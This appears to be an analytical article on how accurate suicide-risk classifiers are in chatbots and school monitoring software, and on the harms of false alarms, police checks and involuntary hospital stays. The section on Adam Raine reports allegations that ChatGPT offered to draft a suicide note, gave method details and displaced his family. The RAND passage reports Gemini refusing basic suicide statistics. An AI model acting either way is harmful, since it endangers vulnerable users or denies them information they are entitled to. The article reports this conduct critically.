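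Combining models did not help either. A majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a macro F1 of 0.542, slightly below Haiku alone. The intervals overlap, so voting may be no worse, but nothing suggests it is better. Having another model weigh the votes, the moderation scores and a profile of eight risk factors reached 0.503, and combining the evidence by fixed rules reached 0.393. Krishnan and colleagues think that voting favours the consensus and loses cases that only the best model got right. The three models also read the same post under the same instructions, so a vote adds no information about the person who wrote it, such as whether they had just phoned a friend.

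The comparison favours the prompted models because Kim wrote the severity definitions, the models' instructions and the labels. He wrote the instructions before he labelled any posts, so he could not have fitted them to his labels. But the prompted models, unlike OpenAI's tool, received his definitions. The researchers acknowledge that they changed the system and the instructions together, so they can't say how much of the gap is due to clinical wording. They did not run the same models with only a basic instruction to grade severity, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

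The sample also contained no ordinary text, so it can't show how often a tool would flag a recipe or a history essay. Its proportions don't represent Reddit either, because the researchers deliberately kept more posts from levels that were running short. Their second set partly makes up for the lack of ordinary text, with 405 sentences written by a clinician, including some as plain as "My shoes are tied." The best model reached a macro F1 of 0.737 on these, but the moderation tool's F1 for the top two levels fell to between 0.40 and 0.43. Krishnan and colleagues attribute this to exaggerated severity, but the tool must also have missed some severe sentences, because a program that called every sentence severe would have scored 0.5.

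### A test on real conversations

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) sampled 20,000 conversations between real users and Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work. All the users had agreed to share their data for research. A language model read each conversation four times to judge whether it showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury.

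Clinicians who could not see the judge's answers read 600 of the conversations, chosen at random, and found six with such content. The judge was set to flag a conversation when at least three of its four readings were positive. It flagged all six, along with five of the other 594, so its specificity was 99.2% but only six of its 11 flags were correct. In a population where one conversation in a thousand had such content, the same error rates would give a PPV of about 11%. Because the sample had only six cases, the judge's true sensitivity could be anywhere from 54% to 100%.

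Ash's live safety classifier, a separate system that triggers a crisis banner, missed 80 conversations in which clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury. It had caught 456 of the conversations that the judge flagged. Even if all of those were genuine, it found at most 85% of the known cases. (In 77 of the 80, the chatbot itself offered crisis resources.)

The researchers narrowed their search for cases the live classifier had missed because clinicians could not keep up with the volume. In September 2025, the researchers sent clinicians every conversation that the judge had flagged at least once and the live classifier had not. Clinicians found nothing of concern in 231 of these 276 conversations. For the December sample, the researchers required three positive readings out of four from the judge. This left 68 conversations for clinicians to read, about half of which were genuine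 cases.

### What a score of 90% means

People tend to read a classifier's score as a probability. Suppose half the messages in a model's training set are positive and the model is perfectly calibrated on that set, so nine in ten messages scored 90% are positive. If a company then runs the model on live traffic in which one message in a thousand is positive, a message scored 90% has about a 0.9% chance of being positive.

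The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A score of 90% is odds of 0.9 to 0.1, or 9. In the training set, the odds before anyone read the message were 1, so the text multiplied them by 9. In live traffic, the odds before reading are 0.001 divided by 0.999, or 1 in 999. Multiplying by 9 gives 9/999, or about 0.009. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability, so the result is 0.009 divided by 1.009, which is about 0.0089, or 0.9%.

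In general, if $s$ is the score, $\pi_0$ the share of positives in training and $\pi_1$ the share in live use, the corrected probability $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

| Score | Odds in the balanced set | Odds in live traffic | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.099 | 9% |
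| 99.9% | 999 | 1 | 50% |

A reviewer could easily treat scores of 99% and 99.9% as the same, but a score of 99% means there is roughly a one in eleven chance that the flag is correct, while 99.9% means an even chance.

The correction assumes that positive and negative messages look the same in the training data as in live traffic, which is rarely true. A model trained to distinguish suicidal messages from questions about insurance has not been trained on song lyrics or crime novels. If live traffic contains many of those, the true probability for a score of 90% may be even lower than the corrected figure.

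Many newer classifiers are language models that output a category without a score, as in the Reddit test. A developer can ask such a model how confident it is, but the answer needs the same scrutiny. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on difficult tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. They did not test suicide risk, but telling passive suicidal thoughts from general misery is difficult, so overconfidence seems likely there.

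### Recalibration and why it wears off

If a company knows the base rate in its live traffic, it can apply the formula above. Usually it doesn't, so it takes a sample of recent messages, has clinicians label them, and fits a curve from the raw scores to the observed frequencies. A common choice, known as Platt scaling, has two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

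In the worked example, only the base rate changed, so $b$ is 1 and $a$ is about −6.9, the natural logarithm of 1/999. If the model also exaggerates differences between messages, the fitted $b$ will be less than 1, which brings extreme scores closer together.

Recalibration keeps the messages in the same order as long as $b$ is positive, so it can't find more people in danger for the same number of flags. But it does show whoever sets the threshold how likely danger is at each score. An executive willing to alert a parent at a score of "90%" might not be willing if the recalibrated probability were 0.9%.

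Labelling the sample is the expensive part. At a base rate of one in a thousand, clinicians who read 10,000 random messages would find about ten positives, too few to fit a reliable curve. The company can sample high-scoring messages more heavily and then weight the results to correct for this. It must still include some low-scoring messages to learn what the classifier misses. Krishnan and colleagues are building a dataset along these lines, with ordinary Reddit posts and a record of each post's chance of selection.

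The curve is accurate only under the conditions in which the company fitted it. If a chatbot gains millions of users who want help with spreadsheets and its base rate halves, the true probability for a low or moderate corrected score also roughly halves, even though suicidal users write the same messages as before.

Vocabulary also changes. The test messages from Nelson and colleagues include "unalive" as a verb and "13'ing" as slang for suicide. A model may underrate the risk in a message if its training data lacked such slang, and a model trained to treat the slang as a warning will overrate the risk once people start using it in jokes.

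The classifier may also change. Developers who request "omni-moderation-latest" from OpenAI's moderation tool get whatever version is current, and a threshold chosen for one version may not suit the next. The threshold may also no longer suit if a new chatbot replaces an old one and people confide in it more readily. OpenAI warns that its estimates of how many users show signs of risk may change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour change.

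No company appears to have published how quickly its suicide classifier loses calibration. The closest evidence comes from Nelson and colleagues, most of whom work for the health technology company Verily, who tested their filter on a second dataset. Sensitivity barely changed, from 99.0% to 98.2%, but specificity fell from 99.2% to 85.9%. At a base rate of 2%, that lowers the PPV from 72% to about 12%. They concluded that even the best models would raise too many false alarms to act without human oversight.

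OpenAI's moderation tool also performed very differently on the two sets. Its specificity fell from 99.9% on the first to 89.9% on the second, while its sensitivity rose from 41.9% to 88.2%. Its sensitivity was low on the first set partly because that set unfairly counted neglect, psychosis and other crises that the tool has no category for.

A company can watch for drift with little effort by tracking the share of messages its classifier flags. A sudden rise could mean that more users are in danger or that many are quoting a popular lyric, and the company can tell which only by labelling recent messages.

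### Jokes, fiction and worry about someone else

A classifier's definition of a problem affects which mistakes it makes. *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026) compared automatic labels with human readings of posts on the social network Bluesky. Labels for mental health problems in general were too often positive, catching jokes, awareness campaigns, messages of support, and people who called the news "depressing". Labels for suicidal thoughts, which were defined more narrowly, more often erred by missing real cases. A company that narrows its definition to avoid flagging jokes is therefore likely to miss more people with real problems.

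Areias and colleagues added a second check. A small, fast classifier reads each message along with the earlier conversation. If it flags the message, a slower model checks whether the message is a metaphor, an exaggeration or an account of something in the past. In a test on single Reddit posts, the pair had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 94%, and the second check had improved the specificity. On simulated conversations, sensitivity was 92% and specificity was 85%. The pair did not wrongly label any of those conversations as self-harm, so the false alarms were about harm to others. Because the second check can only remove flags, it can't recover a message that the fast classifier missed, and it may dismiss a real plan that somebody has phrased as a joke.

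In the Reddit test, OpenAI's moderation tool performed poorly on posts expressing concern for another person. Its F1 was about 0.4 at the Indicator level, which includes such posts, compared with 0.786 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If its scores led to severe action, the people wrongly reported would include those looking after a suicidal friend or relative.

Whether such a flag is a mistake depends on its purpose. Claude's crisis banner is meant to appear for fiction and for worried relatives too, so a flag on a mother's question about her son is correct there, but it would be wrong as evidence that she is suicidal. If a company later used the banner's classifier for account restrictions or alerts, the classifier would still produce all these flags, however accurate it had been at its original task.

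There is little evidence on how often classifiers mistake a story for a confession, or the reverse. Neither the Reddit study nor the tests by Nelson and Areias measured this.

### Hints, codes and long conversations

When people write about suicide indirectly, classifiers mostly err by missing the risk. The Bluesky labels for suicidal thoughts failed on short posts, quotations, veiled wishes to die, and despair that human readers took to be the author's own. In the Reddit test, every method did worst on the Ideation level, where the best F1 was 0.324. That level had only 54 posts, so the figure is uncertain. But part of the difficulty may be that one post often does not contain enough information to tell exhaustion from a wish to die.

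Researchers struggle to obtain genuine messages that hint at suicidal thoughts for their tests. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) prompted a language model to write casual messages that suggest disappearing without mentioning death. A high score on messages like these would show that one model can recognise hints written by another, which may differ from those a frightened person writes.

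Real hints can be more personal than those researchers invent. Stamatis and colleagues describe an Ash user who explained a private code in which shapes represented self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours represented the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier detected no risk, but the chatbot recognised the code and offered crisis resources. A classifier that works from single messages can't decode such messages, however well its developers calibrate it.

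Longer conversations do not seem to reduce accuracy within the range researchers have tested. The two-step system from Areias and colleagues was as accurate in conversations of 19 turns or more as in those of ten or fewer. But the test conversations averaged about 14 turns, and an AI model played the patient. Sophie Rottenberg's real exchange with ChatGPT ran to nearly 1,800 pages. OpenAI has acknowledged that parts of ChatGPT's safety training can degrade in very long chats. That concerns the chatbot's replies, not a separate classifier, but it is a reason not to assume that a classifier tested on conversations of about 20 turns would be as accurate in one of 2,000 turns.

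A classifier also has more chances to be wrong in long conversations. If it wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, and the errors are independent, a person who sends 1,000 harmless messages has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. Real errors cluster, because someone who jokes darkly once will probably do it again, so the risk is lower for most people and higher for a few. A company that acts on users must therefore calibrate its classifier per user rather than per message. Base rates also differ between messages and users. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.15% of weekly users write explicitly about suicidal plans or intent.

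### Other languages and dialects

The Reddit study and the Verily tests used only English, and neither reported results by dialect. A classifier could be less accurate for speakers of African American English or Scottish English without the overall figures showing it.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that models do worse in languages other than English. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) tested how often models were wrong when they expressed certainty on general knowledge questions. GPT-4o's rate was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin, and it was also higher than in English for every other language tested. If suicide classifiers share this pattern, a threshold that developers set on English messages will produce a different mix of errors in other languages.

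Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) lists the share of automated removals that Instagram later reversed, by language, for the first half of 2025. The rate was 6.1% for Spanish and 6.7% for English, but 21.3% for Dutch and 22.1% for Danish. These figures combine every kind of rule-breaking, from nudity to spam, so they may reflect differences in what people post or how often they complain as well as differences in accuracy. They are still a good reason to test a suicide classifier in Danish before relying on it in that language.

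### What platforms publish

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. The public learns little from these reports about how accurately classifiers judge posts about suicide. Meta, for example, reports one overall reversal rate, 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined, and a breakdown by language.

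Meta gives only counts for suicide, self-injury and eating disorders. Instagram removed 122,195 items under those rules in the EU in six months, 71% of them automatically. Users made 11,834 complaints about such removals, and Instagram restored 4,244 items after complaints, some of which may date from before the period. Meta cautions that not every restored item had been removed by mistake, and that some mistaken removals are not reversed. The counts also concern posts that broke the rules, so they do not show how often Instagram correctly identifies a user in danger. They leave out people the system misses, who have no removal to complain about.

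Chatbot companies publish even less about their detectors. Anthropic says it regularly evaluates and updates its detection systems, but its protocol includes no results. OpenAI gave no rate of false alarms or misses with its estimates.

The Ash audit shows that a company can measure its errors on real conversations, but this would be much harder at ChatGPT's base rate. Clinicians would have to read a week of chats from about 67,000 randomly sampled users to find 100 with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They could read fewer if the sample included more chats that the classifier scored as high-risk. Asking users for permission first, as Slingshot did, would make the reading less intrusive, but users who agree may write differently from those who refuse.

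## What happens to people who are flagged and people who are missed

Error rates measure how often flags are wrong, but not what harm the mistakes do or whether correct flags help anyone. Learning that requires following people after a flag, and few organisations publish records that would allow it. American public schools are the best documented, partly because reporters can request their records and watch their board meetings.

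### School alerts in Kansas and Florida

Gaggle's software scans pupils' school accounts for signs of danger. In ten months, it alerted the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be non-issues. More than 200 of these false alarms came from homework. One student said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". The Associated Press obtained the alert data through a public records request for an August 2025 investigation, which ran in The Independent as *Schools are using AI surveillance to protect students*.

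The published figures don't give a false-alarm rate for suicide, because they don't separate self-harm from the other things Gaggle looks for, such as violence and nudity. Software that detected suicide risk well but often flagged harmless photographs could have produced the same total. "Non-issue" is also only an official's judgement, and a pupil could have hidden a real problem. The figures do measure the load on staff and pupils, who dealt with nearly 800 alerts judged to be non-issues, or roughly 18 a week.

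In Polk County, Florida, officers told the school board that their safety programme had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These alerts led to 72 cases under the Baker Act, a state law that lets the authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. About one alert in seven therefore led to an involuntary examination.

Polk and Lawrence probably counted alerts at different stages. If they didn't, and Polk's alerts were as unreliable as Lawrence's, one in seven would be a startling rate. Polk has more than 100,000 pupils, yet its safety programme received fewer than half as many alerts in four years as Lawrence received in ten months. Someone presumably discarded the weaker alerts before the officers saw them. If so, one in seven is the rate for alerts that had already passed a check, and the rate for raw classifier output would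 be much lower.

Officers did not report how many of the 72 cases concerned suicide, what the clinicians found, or how many of the pupils would have been examined anyway. Some of the pupils may have been in real danger. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told the AP that a very high number of children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging, but gave no figure.

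The worst harm in the investigation followed a threat, not a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. After classmates teased a 13-year-old in Tennessee about looking Mexican, she joked in a school chat about killing "all the Mexico's". Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother says that they strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. A 2023 state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the product as he intended. ProPublica reported that a federal judge let the family's lawsuit against the school board proceed in November 2024, finding a "plausible claim" that the board had violated pupils' due process rights by suspending them.

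That arrest is relevant to suicide monitoring, though it shouldn't be counted as one of its harms, because the same software and often the same staff handle both kinds of alert. A rule that requires a school to call the police also prevents anyone from deciding that a message was a stupid joke.

### The Lawrence lawsuit

Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence district in August 2025. They allege that the monitoring is an illegal search of their files and interferes with student journalism. The district denies violating anyone's rights, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*. The district let its $162,000 Gaggle contract end that summer.

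But the district continued monitoring with a similar product, ManagedMethods. It had switched without announcing the change, then argued that the change should end the case. Judge Kathryn Vratil rejected that argument in April 2026 and let the First and Fourth Amendment claims against the district continue, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. She removed the school board and two administrators as defendants. She also dismissed graduated students' requests for an order against the monitoring because it no longer affects them, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*. The district says it needs such software to comply with laws such as the Children's Internet Protection Act.

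The students' main victory so far is over records. Schneider (2026) reports in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* that Vratil ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees because it had broken the state's open records law. The larger case is due for a jury trial in January 2027, so the claim that the monitoring was unconstitutional is still an allegation.

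### How schools count the lives they save

Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and educators elsewhere credit such tools with saving lives. The AP article in The Independent does not explain how either claim was established, and it reports that companies do not disclose their false-alert rates.

A district can easily count the alerts its staff took seriously. Each may have involved a pupil in danger, but it saved a life only if the pupil would otherwise have died and the response prevented it. Robert Litman estimated that three or four in every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. Suppose a district's software flagged 50 pupils, all at high risk, and Litman's estimate applied to them. About two would have died without help, so the alerts could have saved at most about two lives, and fewer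 if a friend or teacher would have noticed the danger anyway.

Saving two lives would justify interrupting many homework assignments. But a district can't tell from the number of alerts whether it saved two lives or none. It would need to compare its pupils with those at similar schools that don't use the software, and because suicide is rare among pupils, the comparison would have to include many schools. Counting suicide attempts treated in hospital would be more practical than counting deaths.

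### When the police come to the door

Most of what researchers know about the danger of police visits comes from counts of shootings. *Mental and behavioral health characteristics among individuals injuriously shot by police* (Ward, Fix and colleagues, 2025) reviewed public reports on 10,615 people whom American police shot and wounded or killed between 2015 and 2020. It found signs of a mental health condition or substance use in 2,454 cases, and 67% of those people died, compared with 52% of the others. In 563 of the 2,454 cases, police were responding to a suicidal or behavioural health crisis, and in 91 they were making a wellbeing check. A clinician or other civilian responder was present in only 21.

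In 81% of these shootings, the person had reportedly threatened or used violence against others. But 245 people had shown only suicidal or self-harming behaviour, so officers sent to prevent a suicide sometimes shoot someone who has not threatened anyone else.

The 91 shootings at wellbeing checks come to about 15 a year. Calculating the risk per visit would also require the number of checks police made, which a dataset of shootings doesn't include. If police made a million checks a year (an invented number), the risk would be about 15 in a million. However, a company's call about a suicidal user might well be recorded as a suicidal crisis, a category with six times as many shootings. *National Burden of Injury and Deaths From Shootings by Police* (2024) reports that injuries at wellbeing checks were among the most often fatal. This is the chance of dying once shot by police, so it doesn't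 give the risk of being shot at a check either.

Even with the higher count, shootings are probably a small part of the harm from mistaken visits, because they are rare. Fright, humiliation in front of neighbours and unwanted trips to hospital must be far more common, but researchers have measured them much less. *The role of police in conducting wellness checks* (2022) examined all 1,114 checks that one mid-sized Canadian agency made in 2020, but it is descriptive and has no comparison group. Only ten of the 63 papers in a recent review, *Mental health and routine police work*, dealt with the experiences of people with mental health problems or their carers. Their findings were mixed. Many of the 60 people interviewed for a study in Canada held positive attitudes towards the police, while participants in an American study expected officers to treat them badly and counted "not being abused"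 as a good outcome.

Nobody seems to have compared suicidal people who received a police check with similar people who did not, so the benefit is as uncertain as the harm. The police may save someone who would otherwise have died, and that possibility is reason enough to send somebody when an overdose is in progress.

There is better evidence on who should respond to mental health calls. San Mateo County in California sent mental health clinicians along with police officers in four cities. Stanford researchers compared monthly records from 26 police areas in those cities with records from 22 areas elsewhere in the county, before and after the programme began, to control for changes that affected both groups equally. Involuntary psychiatric holds fell by about 17%, or roughly 370 over two years, and people became less likely to be the subject of another mental health call, according to CalMatters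 (2025). The researchers did not measure suicides, so the fall in holds is an improvement only if the people left at home were no worse off as a result.

### Hospital stays in borderline cases

Comparing hospitalised patients with those released doesn't show whether hospitalisation helps, because doctors try to keep the patients in most danger. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) avoids this problem by using the way cases are assigned in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone there arrives at an emergency department for an involuntary examination, the next free doctor usually takes the case. Some doctors are much more willing to hospitalise than others, so whether many borderline patients are hospitalised depends on which doctor is free, which is close to random.

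The sample was 16,630 first examinations of adults under 65 between 2014 and 2023, by 424 doctors at 14 hospitals. Doctors near the lenient end of the range hospitalised 64% of their patients and doctors near the strict end 93%. In its simplest form, the calculation divides the difference in outcomes between the two groups of patients by the difference in how many went to hospital:

$$\text{effect of a hospital stay} = \frac{D_{\text{strict}} - D_{\text{lenient}}}{H_{\text{strict}} - H_{\text{lenient}}}$$

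Here $D$ is the share of patients who died by suicide or overdose and $H$ is the share hospitalised. If 1,000 patients saw strict doctors and 1,000 similar patients saw lenient ones, 290 more of the first group would go to hospital, and any extra deaths in that group would be due to those stays. The researchers used the whole range of doctors and compared only patients who came to the same hospital at the same time of day in the same month.

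| Within three months of the examination | Borderline patients if released | Increase caused by a hospital stay |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 1.0 percentage points |
| Charge for a violent crime | 3.3% | 2.6 percentage points |

For these patients, a stay nearly doubled the risk of death, adding about one death per hundred stays. The researchers suspect that lost work and housing are part of the reason. Among patients whose employment records they could match, earnings fell by $1,128, or 19%, in the next quarter. Among people who had not stayed in a homeless shelter during the previous year, shelter use rose by 1.5 percentage points in the following month.

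The estimate applies only to patients whom some doctors would hospitalise and others would release, about 43% of the sample, and not to those whom every doctor would hospitalise. Allegheny's doctors hospitalised 78% of the people they examined, a high share, so their borderline patients may be less ill than borderline patients elsewhere. The outcome counts deaths from suicide and overdose together, and some of the overdoses were accidental. If doctors had released everyone in the borderline group, about 1.1% would have died, or only around 80 people, so the result depends on a small number of deaths. The researchers describe their findings as preliminary, but the increase in deaths mostly held up when they varied the sample and the method in many ways.

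Hospitalization seems to help some patients. A 2026 review, *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization*, summarises a study of veterans' health records in which a hospital stay was associated with fewer later attempts among patients who had attempted suicide in the past day. There was no such association for patients who had only suicidal thoughts or had attempted suicide two to seven days earlier. The study was retrospective, and it counted attempts, whereas the Pennsylvania study counted deaths. If this result holds, hospitalization mainly benefits people who have just attempted suicide, and doctors are least likely to need a classifier to identify them.

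A notice to a relative can lead to an involuntary hospital stay in very few steps. In Allegheny County, a worried relative calls a public hotline, and an official decides whether the person must have an examination. Officials approve 84% of calls, and the police then take the person to hospital. Multiplying this by the 78% whom doctors hospitalise gives a roughly two in three chance that a call ends in an involuntary stay, though the two percentages cover slightly different groups. A relative who calls after an alert from a chatbot company may think she is asking for a check-up.

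The Pennsylvania result also affects the earlier argument that a weak forecast can be worth acting on, because that argument assumes the response helps the people it is meant for. If an involuntary stay harms borderline patients who really are at risk, a more accurate classifier would only select them more reliably for a stay that harms them.

### Losing an account, a file or an answer

There is much less evidence on what happens to people who lose a service after disclosing suicidal thoughts. No study appears to have followed users after a chatbot company closed their accounts for this reason, or compared them with users who kept their accounts.

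Smaller losses are better documented. In Lawrence, in a case unrelated to suicide, the software deleted photographs from photography students' Google Drives because it had flagged them as nudity. Students who had kept copies on their own devices used them to show that it was a false alarm, and the district later adjusted the settings. Those without copies would have lost both their work and the proof that the software was wrong. A person who loses a chat account similarly loses the transcript, which is the best evidence of what they meant.

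A chatbot can also refuse to answer. *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes a RAND Corporation study in which researchers asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide. Google's Gemini was the least likely to answer any of them, including requests for basic statistics, and the lead author, Ryan McBain, thought Google might have "gone overboard". The models tested are now more than a year out of date. The harm from refusing remains hard to measure, since a student who wanted a statistic can find it elsewhere, but a frightened person who is refused may not ask again.

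A suicidal user whose account was closed for their protection would lose more than conversation. Sophie Rottenberg was looking for a job and used ChatGPT mostly as an assistant, for recipes, her CV and cover letters, according to NPR.

### Whether people stop talking

If people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear the response, a harsher response could leave more people undetected. Many young people do hide them. In *Non-disclosing youth*, 39% of young people with suicidal thoughts in the past year had not told their mental health professional. *Characterizing Silence* cites a study by Fox and colleagues in which 22% of adolescents with suicidal thoughts had told nobody.

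Fear of being hospitalised is a common reason people hide their mental health problems. It was the most prominent reason in *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, an analysis of TikTok posts, where some people regretted having been honest with a clinician. Young adults in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* feared that a professional might report them or have them hospitalised. One student held back from a university counsellor because she did not know the state's reporting laws. Uncertainty about the rules can therefore keep people from speaking openly even where the rules are mild. A company could reduce that uncertainty by publishing exactly what happens after a user is flagged.

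A participant in *Trustworthy Crisis Mental Health Care*, a November 2026 study of crisis services, said, "You're gonna say something and it's gonna set off an alarm". The participant feared that the alarm would lead a therapist or social worker to call the police, but the description fits a classifier at least as well.

These studies rely on people's own accounts of their reasons, and TikTok users who post about hiding their symptoms are not a random sample. *Impact of Psychiatric Hospitalization on Trust, Disclosure and Working Alliance* surveyed 62 patients in the Cleveland area who were in a psychiatric hospital or had recently left one. Only 15% trusted their outpatient clinician less afterwards, but 36% said they were now less likely to disclose thoughts of harming themselves. The survey was small and had no comparison group, so it can't establish that hospitalization caused the change.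 It does suggest that someone can still trust a clinician and decide not to tell them everything.

This evidence concerns clinicians, hospitals and police. None of these studies tested whether monitoring software deters people from writing about suicide. The effect could be stronger with software because it scans everyone, including people who would never see a therapist. It could also be weaker, because many pupils don't realise that anyone monitors their chats, according to a Florida education lawyer whom the AP interviewed. Pupils would soon find out, though, if police arrested someone at their school over a message.

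Suppose a banner helps 2% of the people at risk who see it, and a police visit would help 4%. If half of the people at risk stopped writing once they knew the police might come, the visits would help no more people than the banner, even before counting any harm from the visits. The people who stopped writing would also lose any benefit they had been getting from the conversation.

A researcher could test this without sending police to anyone. A company could randomly assign new users to read different true explanations of what happens after a flag, then compare how often each group writes about suicide. Users who read a fuller explanation might disclose less because it frightened them, or more because it reassured them.

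### Recognised, but by nobody who could come

Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts in plain words, and it recognised them. It praised her for sharing them and gave her six steps, including seeing a professional, making a safety plan and calling the 988 crisis line. NPR could not establish whether she contacted 988. Her mother, Laura Reiley, says Sophie was unable to act on much of the advice.

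Rottenberg had moved in with her parents, who could have helped her. They found her a therapist and sat with her in the mornings while she lay in bed with her phone. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself. Her parents learned what she had written only months after her death, when her best friend asked to look at her laptop.

A better classifier alone would have changed nothing in this case, because the information was already in her ChatGPT conversations and no system passed it to a person. OpenAI had not yet introduced alerts to parents or Trusted Contact, and she was an adult who might have refused both. An alert also might not have saved her. Her parents were as well placed to respond to one as almost anyone, but they were already doing a great deal. Her mother believes she might have confided in others without the chatbot, though there is no way to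 test this. The parents decided not to sue. Reiley tells the story publicly and campaigns for the industry to change.

Ateev Mehrotra, a doctor and co-author of the RAND study, said in O'Brien and Ortutay's report that he has a responsibility to intervene when a patient is at high risk, whereas chatbots mostly "put it right back on the person" by giving out a hotline number. Holly Wilcox similarly told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a trained human, and that a suggestion is not enough.

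### The allegations about Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August. OpenAI has not accepted their account, which a court would have to test. His parents say he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and that over thousands of interactions it became his "closest confidant" and sought to displace his family. They allege that it offered to draft a suicide note and gave him detailed information about a method in the hours before he died.

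The family also alleges that OpenAI's system flagged his messages and that no action followed. If that is true, the detector worked, and the failure was in the response to its flags.

OpenAI's first public statement expressed sadness at his death and acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That might explain why ChatGPT's replies got worse, but not why a flag, if there was one, led to no action, since a separate classifier's output doesn't disappear when the chatbot's training degrades.

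A company can score every message for content moderation and use the scores only to block certain replies, so a high score does not necessarily mean that anyone was alerted. If OpenAI did this, no employee ignored a warning about Raine, because the company had never arranged for anyone to receive one. That would arguably be a worse failure than a reviewer overlooking one case, because it would affect every user.

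### A missed flag and an unanswered one

When a classifier misses someone, its developers can lower the threshold, retrain it or give it more context. None of these changes helps when the classifier flags someone and nobody responds. Lowering the threshold can leave more flags unanswered, because the same few reviewers then have more to handle.

The share of people at risk who get effective help is roughly a product of three numbers:

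$$\text{share helped} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{response rate} \times \text{effectiveness}$$

The response rate is the share of correct flags that somebody acts on, and effectiveness is the share of those responses that help. If a classifier has 90% sensitivity, the company using it acts on one correct flag in ten, and half of its responses help, then it helps 4.5% of the people at risk. Raising sensitivity to 99%, which would be very difficult, would increase that to just under 5%. Acting on half of the correct flags from the original classifier would increase it to 22.5%.

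These figures are invented, but low response rates do occur. Clinicians in the veterans' programme initially tried to reach fewer than half of the patients its model had flagged.

The two failures also differ in who is responsible. If a classifier misses a veiled message, its developers may have done everything that anyone could reasonably ask. If it flags a message and nobody responds, the company had the information but either had no plan for acting on it or had a plan that failed. In both cases, outsiders see only that a person wrote about suicide and got no response, so the tests of ChatGPT's parental alerts, in which the alerts came late or never, could not show what had gone wrong.

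A company could settle the matter for each case by recording when the classifier scored a message, which threshold the score crossed, who saw the flag and what they did. Reviewing these records for a sample of people who later died by suicide or attempted it would show whether to improve the model next or the way staff respond to its flags. But companies rarely learn of those outcomes, and Reiley found her daughter's conversations only because a friend thought to look.

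## Whether human reviewers correct the classifier's mistakes

Adding a reviewer helps only if the reviewer's decisions are better than the classifier's. Reviewers have to reject false flags and keep true ones, quickly enough to help users who are in danger. For Trusted Contact, OpenAI's target is to do this within an hour.

Two numbers describe how well they do it. Let $a$ be the share of true flags that reviewers confirm and $b$ the share of false flags that they confirm. Review multiplies the odds that a flag is true by $a/b$:

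$$\frac{\text{PPV}_{\text{after}}}{1-\text{PPV}_{\text{after}}} = \frac{\text{PPV}_{\text{before}}}{1-\text{PPV}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

The imaginary service with a million users had 900 true flags and 9,990 false ones. The table compares the review team imagined for it earlier with two others, also invented:

| Review team | True flags confirmed | False flags confirmed | PPV after review |
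|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms 90% of true flags and 10% of false ones | 810 | 999 | 45% |
| Confirms 99% of everything | 891 | 9,890 | 8.3% |
| Confirms 20% of everything | 180 | 1,998 | 8.3% |

A team that confirms nearly every flag shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and overlook evidence against it. This team sends thousands of needless alerts. A team that lets most flags go by without really looking has alert fatigue, which sets in when people get so many alerts that they stop paying attention. This team leaves 720 people in danger without help. Both failures leave the classifier's positive predictive value unchanged.

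### Pop-ups in three neurology clinics

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee that compared two ways of prompting clinicians to act on a flag. The trial covered 7,732 appointments in neurology clinics, which did not routinely ask every patient about suicide. A model used health records to estimate each patient's risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days, and it flagged the 596 appointments (8%) where the estimate was 2% or more. For about half of these, chosen at random, the clinician got a pop-up window. For the others, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a summary panel of the patient's record, and hovering over them opened the same window.

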